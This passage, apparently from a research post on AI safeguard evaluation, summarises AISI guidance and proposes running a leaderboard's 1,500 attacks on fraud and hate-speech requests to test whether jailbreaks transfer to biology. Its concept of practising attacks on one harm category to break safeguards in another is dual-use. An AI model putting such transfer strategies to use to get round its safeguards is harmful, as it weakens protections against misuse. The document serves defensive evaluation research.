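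Official guidance focuses on how to test safeguards and leaves the choice of harm categories to others. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains the reasoning behind them, which is that machine learning tends to advance faster once researchers agree on a clear problem statement and a way to measure progress. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable.

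A clear problem statement for cross-category transfer would specify where the attacker may practise, which category they are trying to break and which safeguards are active. FAR.AI could supply much of the evidence by also running its leaderboard's 1,500 attacks on eight fraud requests and eight hate speech requests. This would add 24,000 attempts per model to the 60,000 in the current first stage. It would show how many of the attacks that work on fraud or hate speech also make progress in biology, and whether they do any better there than the other attacks.
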